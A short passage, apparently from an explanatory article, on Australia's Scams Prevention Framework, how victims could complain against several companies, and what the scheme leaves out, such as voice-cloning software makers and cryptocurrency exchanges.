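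Australia's Parliament passed the Scams Prevention Framework in February 2025. Under the proposal that Firstlinks summarised, a victim could make one complaint against several companies accused of failing to stop a scam, including banks, phone companies, digital platforms, messaging services and search engines. This spreads responsibility more widely than the British rules, which concentrate on the banks. But the mother who lost A$3,000 would have to show that a company had failed in its duties, perhaps because her bank let through a payment it should have questioned, and she might get nothing back if every company had met its duties.

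Firstlinks' list did not include the makers of voice-cloning software. It also left out cryptocurrency exchanges, although the victim who lost more than A$10 million had paid partly in cryptocurrency.
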